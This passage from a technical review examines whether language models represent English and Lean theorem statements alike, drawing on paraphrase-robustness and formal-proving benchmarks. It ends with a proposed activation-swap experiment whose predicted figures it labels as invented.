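Lean Finder's results come from training designed to bring the embeddings of English and Lean together. Lu and colleagues started with DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, a language model that writes Lean proofs, and used its final-layer activation at the last token as the embedding. They trained the model on 1.4 million pairs of a query and the Lean statement that answers it. The queries include English translations, simulated user questions, descriptions of unfinished proofs, and Lean statements. *ProofBridge* (2025) also uses joint embeddings, but to translate English proofs into Lean.

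For a query *q* with the correct statement *c*⁺, the training minimises

$$-\log \frac{\exp(\cos(q,c^+)/\tau)}{\sum_c \exp(\cos(q,c)/\tau)},$$

where the sum covers the correct statement and a set of wrong ones, and τ = 0.01. The fraction is close to 1 when the correct statement is clearly the most similar. With only one wrong statement, similarities of 0.82 for the correct statement and 0.80 for the wrong one give a fraction of about 0.88. The small τ makes even a difference of 0.02 matter. The training thus rewards the right ranking among Lean statements, and it doesn't require the English and Lean vectors to be identical.

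After this training, Lean Finder ranked the correct Lean statement first for 64.2% of 1,000 English translations and in the top ten for 93.3%. The first version of LeanSearch scored 49.2% and 82.5%. When the queries were Lean statements with a fifth of their tokens replaced at random, Lean Finder ranked the correct statement first for 82.7% and in the top ten for 97.7%. It therefore matched damaged Lean more accurately than intact English, although the damaged statements kept most of their original symbols.

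These results show that a prover can learn to give raw Lean and English similar vectors, but not that DeepSeek-Prover did so before this training. Lu and colleagues used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a much smaller set of added ones. Such a limited change worked, which suggests that much of the necessary information was already in the model's activations. But training on 1.4 million examples could also have taught the model many new connections. Running the same searches with DeepSeek-Prover's original activations, from its middle layers as well as its last, would help distinguish these explanations.

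## Do models treat equivalent statements alike when they formalize and prove them?

Researchers have measured very little inside models that write Lean, but they have often compared what a model writes when given the same theorem in different forms. If a model converts every version into one internal representation and works from that, its success should depend little on which version it receives. Researchers have reworded the English in some experiments, rewritten the Lean in others, and in one asked models to prove the same theorems in both languages.

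### Rewording the English statement

*Characterizing Paraphrase-Induced Failures in Lean 4 Autoformalization* (Feng, Lou and Sharma, 2026) uses 60 rules for rewording English statements. Each rule changes one thing, such as replacing "if … then" with "whenever" or "abelian group" with "commutative group", and leaves LaTeX formulas unchanged. The rules were written for 185 undergraduate theorems from ProofNet#, a version of the ProofNet collection, and the 244 competition problems in miniF2F.

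Seven models translated both wordings of each statement into Lean. Four were general-purpose OpenAI models (o1, o3, o4-mini and GPT-5.4), and three were 7-billion-parameter models specialised in Lean. The program BEq+ then compared each pair of Lean statements by trying to prove each one from the other. A pair counted as consistent if both proofs succeeded, and as inconsistent if either statement failed to compile.

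The OpenAI models were consistent on 19 to 50% of pairs from ProofNet# and 45 to 56% of pairs from miniF2F. The specialised models scored 20 to 56% on ProofNet#. The OpenAI models gave identical answers in 50 tests that repeated the same input, so randomness does not explain the low scores.

Most of the inconsistent pairs contained Lean that didn't compile. For example, o1 correctly used Mathlib's `IsSimpleGroup` for "if |G| = 132 then G is not simple", but for "|G| = 132 implies G is not simple" it wrote `SimpleGroup`, which doesn't exist in Mathlib. Invented names like this caused 34 to 50% of the failures on ProofNet#. On miniF2F, syntax errors and failures to work out types were more common.

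A slip like `SimpleGroup` is weak evidence about how a model represents meaning. These models produce the name one token at a time, and if two names are almost equally probable, a tiny change in the input can switch which one ranks higher. When both versions compiled, they were usually identical or nearly so, although those theorems were probably the easier ones.

The consistency score also depends on how well a model writes Lean. A model that never produced valid code would score 0%, even if rewording had no effect on it. GPT-5.4's translations compiled for 11.7% of the original ProofNet# wordings and 11.4% of the new ones, and for both wordings in 9.7% of pairs. So when the original wording led to valid Lean, the new wording did too about 83% of the time. For the four OpenAI models on the two collections, this share ranges from 55% to 92%, which suggests that rewording matters much less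 than the consistency scores imply.

The consistency scores are doubtful. The study's definition requires both outputs in a consistent pair to compile, but it reports 19 to 56% of pairs as consistent when both outputs compiled in only 7 to 21%. The paper does not explain this discrepancy.

Comparing a formalization with a reference statement can also mislead. One of the study's examples is the theorem that, for n > 1, the integers modulo n are not a group under multiplication. Given the original wording, o3 wrote `¬ Nonempty (Group (ZMod n))`, which BEq+ judged equivalent to the reference. This statement is false, because it says that no operation makes these n elements a group, and addition does. When "Prove that" was changed to "We show that", o3 wrote that some element has no inverse. Feng and colleagues count this as an error, although the statement is true and matches the English.

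Moore and Shah's earlier study, *Evaluating Autoformalization Robustness via Semantically Similar Paraphrasing* (2025), found that rewording can also help. GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote new English versions of problems, then translated them into Isabelle or Lean. The table shows how often the first attempt compiled.

| Translator and language | Original English | GPT's version | Claude's version |
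|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, Isabelle | 12.3% | 20.9% | 13.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Isabelle | 10.7% | 12.7% | 8.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Lean | 9.7% | 7.3% | 7.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Lean | 37.5% | 45.3% | 47.2% |

The models wrote the new versions from the formal statements, not from the original English, so the new wording may state details that the original left out or follow the order of the formal code. That would make translation easier for reasons unrelated to how a model represents the theorem.

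### Translating whole proofs

Besides changing individual proof steps, Gui and colleagues reworded entire theorems and proofs. Two language models each wrote a free paraphrase and a step-by-step version, which gave five styles including the original. A translation counted as fully correct if Lean accepted it and one of those two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged that both the statement and the proof matched the English. A human checker agreed with 94 of 100 verdicts on statements and 90 of 100 on proofs.

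On miniF2F, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model built to prove theorems rather than translate proofs, got 1.2% of problems fully correct (about 3) with the original style and 12.7% (about 31) with one of the free paraphrases. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general-purpose model, ranged from 17.2% to 22.5%. The table compares each model's results for the original style with those for its best style.

| Model and style | Accepted by Lean | Statement matches | Proof matches | Fully correct |
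|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover, original | 5.7% | 57.4% | 40.2% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-Prover, free paraphrase | 28.7% | 64.3% | 40.2% | 12.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, original | 46.3% | 82.0% | 36.5% | 17.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, step by step | 53.7% | 81.1% | 36.1% | 22.5% |

For both models, the new style mainly affected whether Lean accepted the code. Scores for the meaning of the proofs hardly changed, and scores for the meaning of the statements changed only for DeepSeek-Prover, by 7 points. This is easier to explain if the models understood the styles about equally well but had unequal luck or skill in writing valid Lean.

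No style was best for every model. ProofBridge, which is built for translating proofs, did best on miniF2F's original wording. On the second collection, MATH-500, paraphrasing lowered Gemini's score from 26.4% to about 24%.

Some of the variation is random, because the models chose tokens with some randomness and the main experiment used one output per input. Gui and colleagues drew eight outputs per input from ProofBridge and compared them in pairs. Only one of the two outputs was fully correct in 18.4% of pairs from the same input and 20.1% of pairs from different styles of the same problem. Changing the style had a small but fairly consistent effect, raising this rate by 0.2 to 1.7 percentage points across three models and both collections.

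### Rewriting the Lean statement

Olejniczak, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026), in *What are the Right Symmetries for Formal Theorem Proving?*, tested the formal side. They define success invariance as the property that a prover is equally likely to prove any two equivalent statements. If *s*(*T*) is the probability that a single attempt proves the statement *T*, then

$$s(T) = s(T') \quad \text{whenever } T \text{ and } T' \text{ are equivalent.}$$

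To measure how far provers are from this, they built miniF2F-rw. GPT-5.4 wrote 5 to 15 new versions of each of miniF2F's 488 Lean statements, which consist of a validation set and a test set. For example, one problem concerns a finite set S of natural numbers:

```
(h : ∀ x, x ∈ S ↔ 0 < x ∧ x ^ 2 + 4 * x + 4 < 20) : S.card = 2
(h : ∀ x, x ∈ S ↔ 0 < x ∧ (x + 2) ^ 2 < 20) : 2 = S.card
```

Both versions state that S, which contains only 1 and 2, has two elements. Olejniczak and colleagues kept a new version only if they had Lean proofs that it and the original implied each other. They also removed versions that made a problem trivial or needlessly complicated, which left 5,726.

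This check is stricter than BEq+. It requires a proof that each hypothesis of one version follows from the hypotheses of the other, and that one conclusion implies the other. A prover therefore cannot pass by proving one theorem from scratch without using the other.

The table shows the share of problems each prover solved within eight attempts when given either the original statement or one randomly chosen new version. The provers in the last three rows write out informal reasoning before the Lean proof.

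| Prover | Validation, original | Validation, rewritten | Test, original | Test, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 57.7% | 51.6% | 51.7% | 47.4% |
| Goedel-Prover-DPO | 58.6% | 53.9% | 52.9% | 49.5% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 78.4% | 71.1% | 61.7% | 59.7% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, reasoning | 78.1% | 75.9% | 71.0% | 68.5% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, reasoning | 81.1% | 79.5% | 74.6% | 72.9% |
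| Kimina-Prover-Distill-8B, reasoning | 73.4% | 70.9% | 68.2% | 66.5% |

Every prover did better on the originals. Olejniczak and colleagues suggest that reasoning makes provers less sensitive to the form of a statement, but the table only partly supports this. With reasoning, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B's drop shrank from 7.3 to 2.2 points on the validation set. On the test set, the drop was 2.0 points without reasoning and 2.5 with it.

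DeepSeek-Prover's larger loss on the validation set may come from familiarity with the problems' wording. Developers use validation problems to choose between versions of a model, which can favour versions that do well on that exact wording. This advantage would disappear when the wording changes, however the model represents the mathematics.

The effects on individual theorems are much larger than the averages, because some new versions are easier for a prover and others are harder, and these differences offset each other. In a few cases, DeepSeek-Prover failed all 64 attempts at the original but succeeded in all 16 attempts at a new version.

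Such differences don't always mean that a model represents the two statements differently, because one can need a longer proof than the other. Lean doesn't automatically treat `n + 1` and `1 + n` as the same expression, so a proof that works for one can fail for the other. Even an ideal prover would need an extra step, which gives a weaker prover another chance to make a mistake.

Equal success can also be uninformative. Some provers receive only a list of current hypotheses and goals that Lean computes from the theorem, not the theorem's text, and write one tactic at a time. If two statements produce the same list, these provers must treat them alike, because Lean has already removed the difference from their input.

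### Trying several versions of a statement

Olejniczak and colleagues also reduced the sensitivity without retraining the provers, by dividing the attempts among several versions of a statement. Suppose a prover never proves a theorem in one form but succeeds in 40% of attempts at another. Two attempts at one form, chosen at random, will produce a proof 32% of the time on average (0% for the first form and 64% for the second), while one attempt at each form will produce a proof 40% of the time.

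For a new problem, their system rewrites expressions in the problem using Mathlib's equality and equivalence theorems. Lean can then turn a proof of the new version into a proof of the original. The system keeps the original and the seven new versions to which the prover assigns the highest average probability per token, so it favours statements whose text the prover predicts well.

With 64 attempts, this raised DeepSeek-Prover's score on miniF2F's test set from 66.8 to 67.6% without reasoning. Goedel-Prover-DPO did slightly worse on the same test set than it did with the original statements alone. On Ineq-Comp, a collection of inequalities with algebraically transformed versions that can often be proved in a similar way, DeepSeek-Prover's score rose from 37.3 to 45.5% on the transformed problems but fell from 66.7 to 64.7% on the untransformed ones. The method works by finding a more familiar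 form of a statement, and it seems to help most when the original form is unusual.

### The gap between English and Lean proofs

*MA-ProofBench* (Pu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows the most striking difference between notations. It contains 200 theorems from mathematical analysis, half from undergraduate exercises and half from qualifying exams for doctoral students. Each of three models wrote one English proof per theorem, which GPT-5.5 graded, and had 32 attempts at a Lean proof, starting from a Lean statement that human experts had checked. The table shows how many of the 100 theorems at each level the models proved.

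| Model | English, undergraduate | English, doctoral | Lean, undergraduate | Lean, doctoral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 90 | 75 | 1 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 85 | 66 | 7 | 2 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 66 | 42 | 1 | 0 |

Lenient grading of the English proofs is unlikely to explain a difference between 90 and 1, especially since the models had many more attempts in Lean. GPT-5.5 may still have missed some gaps in the English proofs, whereas Lean rejects any proof with a gap.

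Pu and colleagues attribute most of the gap to the difficulty of turning an argument into Lean. The models usually worked out an informal proof first, then tried to translate it. In a sample of failures from three models, the main problems were references to Mathlib results that don't exist or don't fit, and proofs with missing parts. The models also confused the real numbers with Mathlib's type for non-negative real numbers and infinity, which measure theory uses for the sizes of sets. An English proof can often leave that distinction to the reader.

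A model's skill at writing proofs in English did not predict its skill in Lean. GLM-5.1 wrote more correct English proofs than DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking but proved fewer theorems in Lean. Nemotron-3-Nano, a much smaller model that NVIDIA had trained on many Lean proofs, solved four of the undergraduate problems in Lean, more than GLM-5.1 or Qwen3-235B. Training on Lean seems to matter a great deal.

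GPT-5.5 did best in Lean, proving 16% of the undergraduate problems and 5% of the doctoral ones in eight attempts. These scores probably understate what current models can do, because the newest models tested, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, date from the first half of 2026. Each model also had to write the whole proof without seeing Lean's error messages. On the easier problems of miniF2F, Seed-Prover, a system that combines a model with formal checking and search, had already reached 100%. The size of the gap therefore depends on the subject and on the tools a model can use.

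### When English reasoning helps with Lean

Writing an English proof first can improve the Lean proof. In *MathCoPilot*'s (2026) tests, this raised the success rates of Gemini and GPT models by 14 percentage points and that of Claude Opus by 19. It wasn't enough in one of the paper's examples, which required estimating a difficult integral. All three models found the right method, but each Lean proof still contained `sorry`, the keyword that marks an unfinished part.

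These gains show that English reasoning can guide a Lean proof within the same response, but a model could get them by translating its own English text piece by piece, without a shared representation. The English proof also breaks a hard task into smaller ones, which would help a model whether or not it represents English and Lean the same way.

Stating a question in Lean sometimes takes mathematical work that stating it in English doesn't. The question "What are the real roots of x² − 4x?" becomes a theorem in Lean only after someone supplies the answer, {0, 4}. Sivakumar, Borchert and colleagues (2025) tested 457 such problems in *Conjecturing*. GPT-4.1 included the answer correctly in 79% of its Lean statements when it was given the answer, and in 27% when it had to find the answer itself. A method that alternates English reasoning with short Lean steps raised the 27% to 56%. A poor translation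 score can therefore reflect failure to solve the problem rather than failure to express it in Lean.

Models seem to read Lean better than they write it. While building *MathAdv* (2026), a collection of advanced problems, the researchers found that general-purpose models could often explain what Lean code meant and notice errors of meaning, but sometimes wrongly predicted that valid code would not compile. So the researchers used models to check meaning and used Lean to check syntax and types. They give no success rates for this comparison. Models can also misjudge meaning, as LeanScorer did with slightly altered Lean statements.

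### Training in one language, testing in another

Researchers can also use training to look for shared representations. If a model learns something from Lean proofs and can use it in another formal language, at least part of what it learned does not depend on Lean's notation.

*ProofWala* (2025) reports such a transfer from Lean to Rocq. In category theory, a model trained on both languages proved some Rocq theorems that a model trained only on Rocq could not. For many of these, the Lean training data contained a similarly structured theorem, such as one about adjunctions (a kind of correspondence between two categories). The researchers contrast this with human languages, where training on more languages can make a model worse at some of them.

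The match between theorems makes a shared representation plausible, but the comparison needs two controls. The first is a third model trained on the same amount of Lean from unrelated subjects, because extra Lean data gives a model more practice at proving things in general. The second is a check of how often the Rocq theorems that the combined model failed to prove also had similar Lean theorems. If similar theorems were just as common among the failures, they may not explain the successes.

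Even if transfer between Lean and Rocq is real, it would not establish transfer between Lean and English. Lean and Rocq are both based on dependent type theory and their proofs use similar tactics, so a model could share representations among formal languages while keeping English separate.

Results for translation from English are mixed. Jiang, Li and Jamnik concluded in 2024 that training on several formal languages helps, but *Lean-ing on Quality* (2025) argues that high-quality data works better than diverse data in many languages. These positions are compatible, since a small set of accurate examples could improve a model more than a large set of poor ones even if knowledge carries over between languages.

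Training on Lean can also improve a model's output without improving how it interprets English. The agreement of Khaitan and colleagues' model with the informal passages did not improve, so the model may have learned mainly how research projects write Lean.

### Separate representations or weak Lean?

A model should succeed at different rates in English and Lean if it represents them separately, or if it has one shared representation but doesn't know Lean's syntax or Mathlib's names well enough. GLM-5.1's scores of 90 and 1 fit either explanation. The table lists some observations that would help tell them apart.

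| Observation | If representations are separate | If meaning is shared but Lean is weak |
|---|---|---|
| The model can search Mathlib and see Lean's error messages | Many errors of meaning remain | Most of the gap disappears |
| The model answers English questions about a Lean statement | It does much worse than for the English version | It does almost as well |
| The model misunderstands a theorem in English | It often makes a different mistake in Lean, or none | It makes the same mistake in Lean |
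| The model learns an invented concept from English text only | It cannot use the concept in Lean | It can, once it knows the Lean name |

The first row is the easiest to test, and some of the evidence already favours weak Lean. In Gui and colleagues' experiment, changes of style had a much larger effect on whether code compiled than on its judged meaning. Many of the failures that Feng and colleagues and Pu and colleagues examined also involved names, types or syntax. However, such errors can hide errors of meaning, because a model that cannot write a valid statement cannot write a valid but wrong one. Giving models a list of the Mathlib names they need would remove some of that uncertainty.

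For the second row, the questions should depend on meaning and have answers that don't appear in the text. A model could be asked whether the Lean statement a − b + b = a holds for a = 2 and b = 3, first as natural numbers and then as integers. If it answers correctly for the English version but not the Lean version, poor Lean writing cannot explain the error. The question should include Lean's definition of subtraction to rule out a failure to recall it.

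The third row requires results for individual theorems, not just totals. Difficult theorems are likely to cause failures in both languages even if the representations are separate, so comparing specific mistakes is more useful. For instance, a model whose English proof wrongly assumes that a function is continuous might add the same assumption in Lean. Researchers would have to ask for the Lean proof in a fresh session, because a model that can see its earlier English proof could copy the error.

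The fourth row describes a stricter version of the *ProofWala* experiment. Because the concept is invented and the model is trained on it only in English, the model can't already know it from Lean code or have learned it from paired English and Lean versions. The model would still need a Lean name for the concept, which the prompt could give without defining it. If the model then proved simple theorems about the concept in Lean, it must have connected what it learned in English with the formal notation.

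Even a model that produced this result could store the concept in an English form and convert it whenever it writes Lean, as the pivot hypothesis proposes. A reliable conversion would produce the same outputs as a shared representation, so only the model's activations could show which one it uses.

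## What experiment would settle the question for theorems?

The experiment proposed below measures a model's activations as well as its outputs. It adapts methods from the studies of human languages, arithmetic and code. All its predicted results are invented.

The model must have open weights, because researchers need to read and replace its activations. It must also translate the chosen theorems reliably, which rules out hard ones. *ITPEval* (Wu, George and Anandkumar, 2026) tested five models on translating files of statements between four proof assistants, and even the best produced well-formed code for only 29.1% of them.

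### Twelve versions of each theorem

For each theorem, researchers prepare an English version in words only, a LaTeX version in symbols only, a Lean version and an Isabelle version. They also write a near-miss of each version, which looks almost the same but has a different meaning, and a rewording, which keeps the meaning but looks different, for a total of 12 texts per theorem. In Lean, the running example could be reworded by replacing `Even (n ^ 2)` and `Even n` with `2 ∣ n ^ 2` and `2 ∣ n`.

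| Change | Original | Near-miss | Near-miss true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | If n² is even, then n is even | If n is even, then n² is even | yes |
| Inequality | x² ≥ 0 for every real x | x² > 0 for every real x | no |
| Quantifiers | For every natural number there is a larger one | There is a natural number larger than every natural number | no |
| Hypothesis | If p is an odd prime and p divides n², then p divides n | If p is a prime and p divides n², then p divides n | yes |

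Some near-misses should be true. If all the originals were true and all the near-misses false, a model could tell them apart by truth alone.

Existing collections contain true near-misses by accident. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, point to a ProofNet theorem about linear maps that omits the textbook's condition that a vector space is finite-dimensional. They call the condition essential, but the theorem also holds in infinite dimensions given the axiom of choice, which Lean includes. The Lean version is therefore true but more general than the exercise.

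### Where the statements could come from

No available collection has all 12 versions, but several have some of them. *PutnamBench* (Tsoukalas, Lee and colleagues, 2024) contains university competition problems formalized by hand in both Lean and Isabelle. *ITPEval* includes miniF2F problems in Lean, Isabelle, Rocq and HOL Light, another proof assistant. For near-misses, *FormalRx* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 4 to introduce errors of 28 kinds into correct Lean statements and kept only the altered statements that still compiled.

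| Source | What it offers | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Tsoukalas and colleagues | 640 problems in English, Lean and Isabelle | Near-misses and rewordings |
| Wu, George and Anandkumar | 316 problems in four formal languages | Near-misses and rewordings |
| Azerbayev and colleagues | 371 theorems in LaTeX and an older version of Lean | Isabelle, near-misses and rewordings |
| Wang and colleagues | 52,521 near-misses in Lean | Near-misses in other notations |
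| Olejniczak and colleagues | Rewordings of miniF2F's Lean statements | Rewordings in other notations |

About 60% of the Putnam problems ask for an answer, so they become theorems only once someone supplies it. The informal versions also mix words with formulas, so researchers would have to separate them into prose and LaTeX. Mathlib could supply rewordings that people wrote for their own purposes. *Hashing Theorems Modulo Rewrites and Binder Permutation Enables Equivalence Search* (2026) describes a tool that searches 200,000 Mathlib theorems for duplicates. For each pair it finds, the tool produces a proof of equivalence that Lean's kernel checks.

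Anyone running the experiment would need to recheck all the data they borrow. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on about 10,000 problems from five collections, including miniF2F and ProofNet, and got 4,833 warnings. Many problems appear in several copies and some warnings are false alarms, but 398 of the warnings came with a machine-checked certificate, such as a counterexample. Wang and colleagues' near-misses seem more reliable, since a manual check found 98% of a sample of 200 correctly labelled. However, Claude wrote both the errors and most of the labels, and an error made by adding a condition would leave the meaning unchanged if that condition already followed from the others.

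For PutnamBench, writing one formal statement took about 25 minutes and checking it took another 10. At that rate, writing and checking three versions of each of 200 theorems in both Lean and Isabelle would take 700 hours. The actual time should be lower, because most near-misses are small edits.

### Statements the model has memorised

A model that has seen a theorem in both English and Lean may have learned to connect those particular texts. Researchers can check for this by giving the model the first half of a Lean statement and seeing whether it reproduces arbitrary details of the rest. For example, the Lean version of one Putnam problem names a hypothesis `hXcard`, and a model that supplies this name has probably seen the file. Researchers can then report results separately for theorems the model recalls and those it doesn't.

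Renaming is a stronger control. In *Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers*, Li (2026) replaced the names in 68 Lean exercises about natural numbers with random strings. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 proved significantly fewer of the renamed theorems. Three models trained to reason at length showed no significant loss, but all five models took longer. But renaming leaves the structure of arithmetic intact, so a model could still recognise addition under another name.

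New definitions avoid this problem. Researchers could tell the model in English that a number is "tolven" if its last digit is 3 or 7, and state that the square of every tolven number ends in 9. The Lean version would use another invented name, so that the spelling cannot connect the two:

```
def Brask (n : ℕ) : Prop := n % 10 = 3 ∨ n % 10 = 7
theorem brask_sq (n : ℕ) (h : Brask n) : n ^ 2 % 10 = 9
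```

The converse, that a number is tolven if its square ends in 9, is also true and makes a good near-miss.

Research on programming gives some reason to expect that models can carry a new definition from one notation to another. Christensen (2026) found in *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* that training a model on arbitrarily defined functions in one programming language also helped it use those functions in other languages.

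Two existing collections offer definitions that are unfamiliar but more natural. *TaoBench* (Taylor, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives 150 analysis exercises in two equivalent Lean forms, one using the definitions in Tao's textbook and the other using Mathlib's. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B proved 104 of the Mathlib versions but only 62 of the Tao versions. Part of that gap may arise because Mathlib already has many theorems about its own definitions. *Definition Grounding in Theory-Level Auto-formalization* (2026) selects textbook chapters whose main definitions are close to Mathlib's subject matter but mostly missing from Mathlib.

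### Similarity, probes and features

The first measurement is similarity, with near-misses as the bar. For a theorem *T* and its near-miss *T′*, the margin is

$$m = \cos\big(h_{\text{Lean}}(T),\,h_{\text{English}}(T)\big) - \cos\big(h_{\text{Lean}}(T),\,h_{\text{English}}(T')\big).$$

A positive margin means the Lean version is closer to its own English translation than to the English near-miss. A harder test uses the near-miss in Lean, which shares almost all its tokens with the original. The converse of the running example is especially useful because it has the same words in a different order.

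Researchers should use one set of theorems to choose the layers and another to test them. Bogdanov and Huang chose the run of neighbouring layers with the highest average CKA between languages, and the same method would work here.

Next, one could train a probe on English statements to distinguish "if n² has the property, then n has it" from its converse, then test it on Lean. The probe cannot do this from word counts, and rewordings such as "n is even whenever n² is" prevent it from relying on word order. All versions of a theorem must be in the training data or all in the test data, as *Beyond Accuracy* did with translations of school problems. With 200 test statements, guessing would score above 57% only about 2% of the time.

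A second probe could help distinguish a pivot through English from a space that is new to every notation. The English word "even" has its own direction from the start, and the layers add to the residual stream without automatically erasing that direction. The LaTeX `2 \mid n` starts without it. If the model pivots through English, the middle layers should add that direction to the LaTeX, and a probe trained on English in an early layer should also work on LaTeX in a middle layer. Lean would be a poor choice for this test because `Even` is almost an English word.

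To measure feature overlap, researchers should compare only the features that change when the theorem does. Suppose eight sparse autoencoder features switch on or off when "even" becomes "divisible by 3" in English, and eight do so in Lean. If four features are in both sets, the Jaccard overlap is 4/12, or 0.33. This method excludes features for code, prose or mathematics in general, because they don't change. The baseline is the overlap between two English wordings of the same change.

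### Swapping "even" for "divisible by 3"

The decisive measurement is a causal swap. The model receives a few examples of translation into Lean, followed by the English sentence "If the square of a natural number n is even, then n is even." While it translates, researchers replace what it holds at the word "even":

1. They run the model on the LaTeX sentence `3 \mid n^2 \implies 3 \mid n` and save its activations at both occurrences of `\mid`. The activation at "3" would be too early, because the model has not yet read that 3 divides something.
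2. They run the model on the English sentence and replace the activations at the first and second "even" with those from the first and second `\mid`.
3. They make the replacement in a middle layer and every later layer.
4. They let the model write the whole Lean statement.

The swap's position and layers follow Dumas and colleagues. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) explains that later computation tends to suppress a swap at the last token in a single layer. When the swap is at the concept's own word, attention still has to carry the new information to the answer.

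| Lean output | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| `(h : 3 ∣ n ^ 2) : 3 ∣ n` | The later layers can use the LaTeX activations |
| `(h : Even (n ^ 2)) : Even n` | They ignore the swap, or find "even" elsewhere |
| `(h : 3 \mid n ^ 2) : 3 \mid n` | The property arrives together with its notation |
| Other invalid code | The activations do not fit the new context |

The theorem about 3 is also well known, so a small intervention might be enough to make the model output it from memory. Swapping only the second "even" avoids this. The output should then be `(h : Even (n ^ 2)) : 3 ∣ n`, which is valid Lean but false for n = 2, and the model is unlikely to have memorised it.

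Scoring has to cover the whole statement. Körner and colleagues scored complete words because different words, such as "organ" and "organizer", may begin with the same token. In Lean, `3 ∣ n` and `n % 3 = 0` begin differently but mean the same thing. Lean can check that the output is well formed, but in *ITPEval* an automatic test proved only 174 of 322 well-formed translations equivalent to the reference. Some of the others may also have been correct.

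A good test would compare hypotheses with hypotheses and conclusions with conclusions, as Olejniczak and colleagues did, with people checking the uncertain cases. Ordinary logical equivalence would not work as a score, because any two theorems are equivalent, so the swap would appear to succeed even if it changed nothing.

Replacing a whole activation has another weakness. Even if the model's representations are separate, it knows how to translate LaTeX into Lean and might use that route to read the inserted activation. Adding only a difference is more informative:

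$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{even}}^{\text{English}} + \left(h_{3\,\mid}^{\text{LaTeX}} - h_{2\,\mid}^{\text{LaTeX}}\right).$$

Suppose a toy model represents each statement with four numbers, which stand for "divisible by 2", "divisible by 3", "English" and "LaTeX". "Divisible by 2" in English is (1, 0, 1, 0). Subtracting "divisible by 2" in LaTeX from "divisible by 3" in LaTeX gives (0, 1, 0, 1) − (1, 0, 0, 1) = (−1, 1, 0, 0). Adding this difference to "divisible by 2" in English gives (0, 1, 1, 0), which is "divisible by 3" in English.

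If the toy model instead has separate numbers for each property in each notation, the English "even" might be (1, 0, 0, 0) and the LaTeX difference (0, 0, −1, 1). Their sum is (1, 0, −1, 1), which still contains the English "even" because subtracting the LaTeX version cannot remove it.

Earlier experiments have changed content without changing notation. Christensen used steering to change which function a model wrote without changing the programming language, and to change the language without changing the function. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) reports that a narrower intervention, swapping only the outputs of attention heads that copy word meanings, changed the concept in a translation but not the output language. For theorems, swapping only those heads' outputs might transfer less of the LaTeX notation along with the content.

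### Baselines and predictions

The same-notation baseline, which takes "divisible by 3" from an English sentence instead of a LaTeX one, will probably fall short of 100%. When Körner and colleagues took a replacement concept from a prompt with the same pair of languages, the model did no better than in ordinary translation, and often did worse for less common languages. They suggest that some information from the original prompt survives the swap.

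The random baseline uses an activation from an unrelated LaTeX sentence, or a random difference of the same length. A third control inserts the activation for `2 \mid`, which should leave the meaning unchanged. If that insertion often produces broken Lean, the swap itself is damaging the computation.

The experiment needs more than one pair of properties. Thirty properties of natural numbers, such as being prime or a perfect square, would give 30 × 29 = 870 ordered pairs, as many as *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* used for countries and capitals. In that paper, a swap counted as successful if it made the new answer at all more likely, but here the model would have to write the new statement in full.

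The table gives invented results under each hypothesis. All figures are percentages except the feature overlap. Chance is 50% for the similarity and probe tests in the first, third and fourth rows.

| Measurement | One shared space | Pivot through English | Small shared part | Separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lean is closer to its English translation than to the English near-miss | 95 | 90 | 75 | 50 |
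| Lean is closer to its English translation than to the Lean near-miss | 75 | 65 | 2 | 0 |
| Probe from English to Lean | 90 | 85 | 80 | 50 |
| Probe from early English to middle-layer LaTeX | 55 | 80 | 55 | 50 |
| Overlap of changed features (0.60 within English) | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| LaTeX swap, whole activation | 70 | 65 | 20 | 20 |
| LaTeX swap, difference only | 70 | 65 | 55 | 1 |
| Same-notation swap, either method | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
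| Random swap, either method | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The idea of a single shared space would be hard to defend if whole-activation swaps usually worked within English but failed when the activations came from LaTeX. It would also count against the idea if most Lean statements were closer to their Lean near-misses than to their English translations.

The pivot hypothesis predicts that the early English probe works on LaTeX. If the probe fails, that would be only moderate evidence against the hypothesis, because the model could convert LaTeX into a form of English that appears only in later layers.

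If the difference swap did no better than the random one, there would be little evidence that the representations share even a small part. If swapping whole activations worked as well as swapping differences, and Lean statements were usually closer to their English translations than to their near-misses, the shared part would not be small.

If a model represents theorems separately in each format, the difference swap should fail. If the swap instead succeeds well above the random baseline, including for invented definitions and when only the second "even" changes, that would be strong evidence against separate representations. Researchers would still have to check that the altered activations stay within their natural range, since Grant and colleagues found that unnatural activations can produce the right answer through a process the model doesn't normally use.

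None of these failures would mean much if the same-notation swap also failed. The results could also differ by concept. A model might use one representation of evenness across notations but separate ones for rarer ideas, so researchers should report results for each concept as well as the average.

### Why a whole theorem is harder to test than a word

The swap above changes a property carried by a few tokens, but quantifier order isn't carried by any such tokens. "For every n there is a larger m" and "there is an m larger than every n" use nearly the same words, arranged differently. Researchers would therefore have to replace activations across a longer stretch of text, and the LaTeX and English stretches would have different numbers of tokens.

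*Can you map it to English?* (2025) turns its tasks into multiple-choice questions so that the last tokens match across languages. An experiment on theorems could do the same by following each theorem with a question about what it implies. But activations at the end of the question might then contain little more than the answer.

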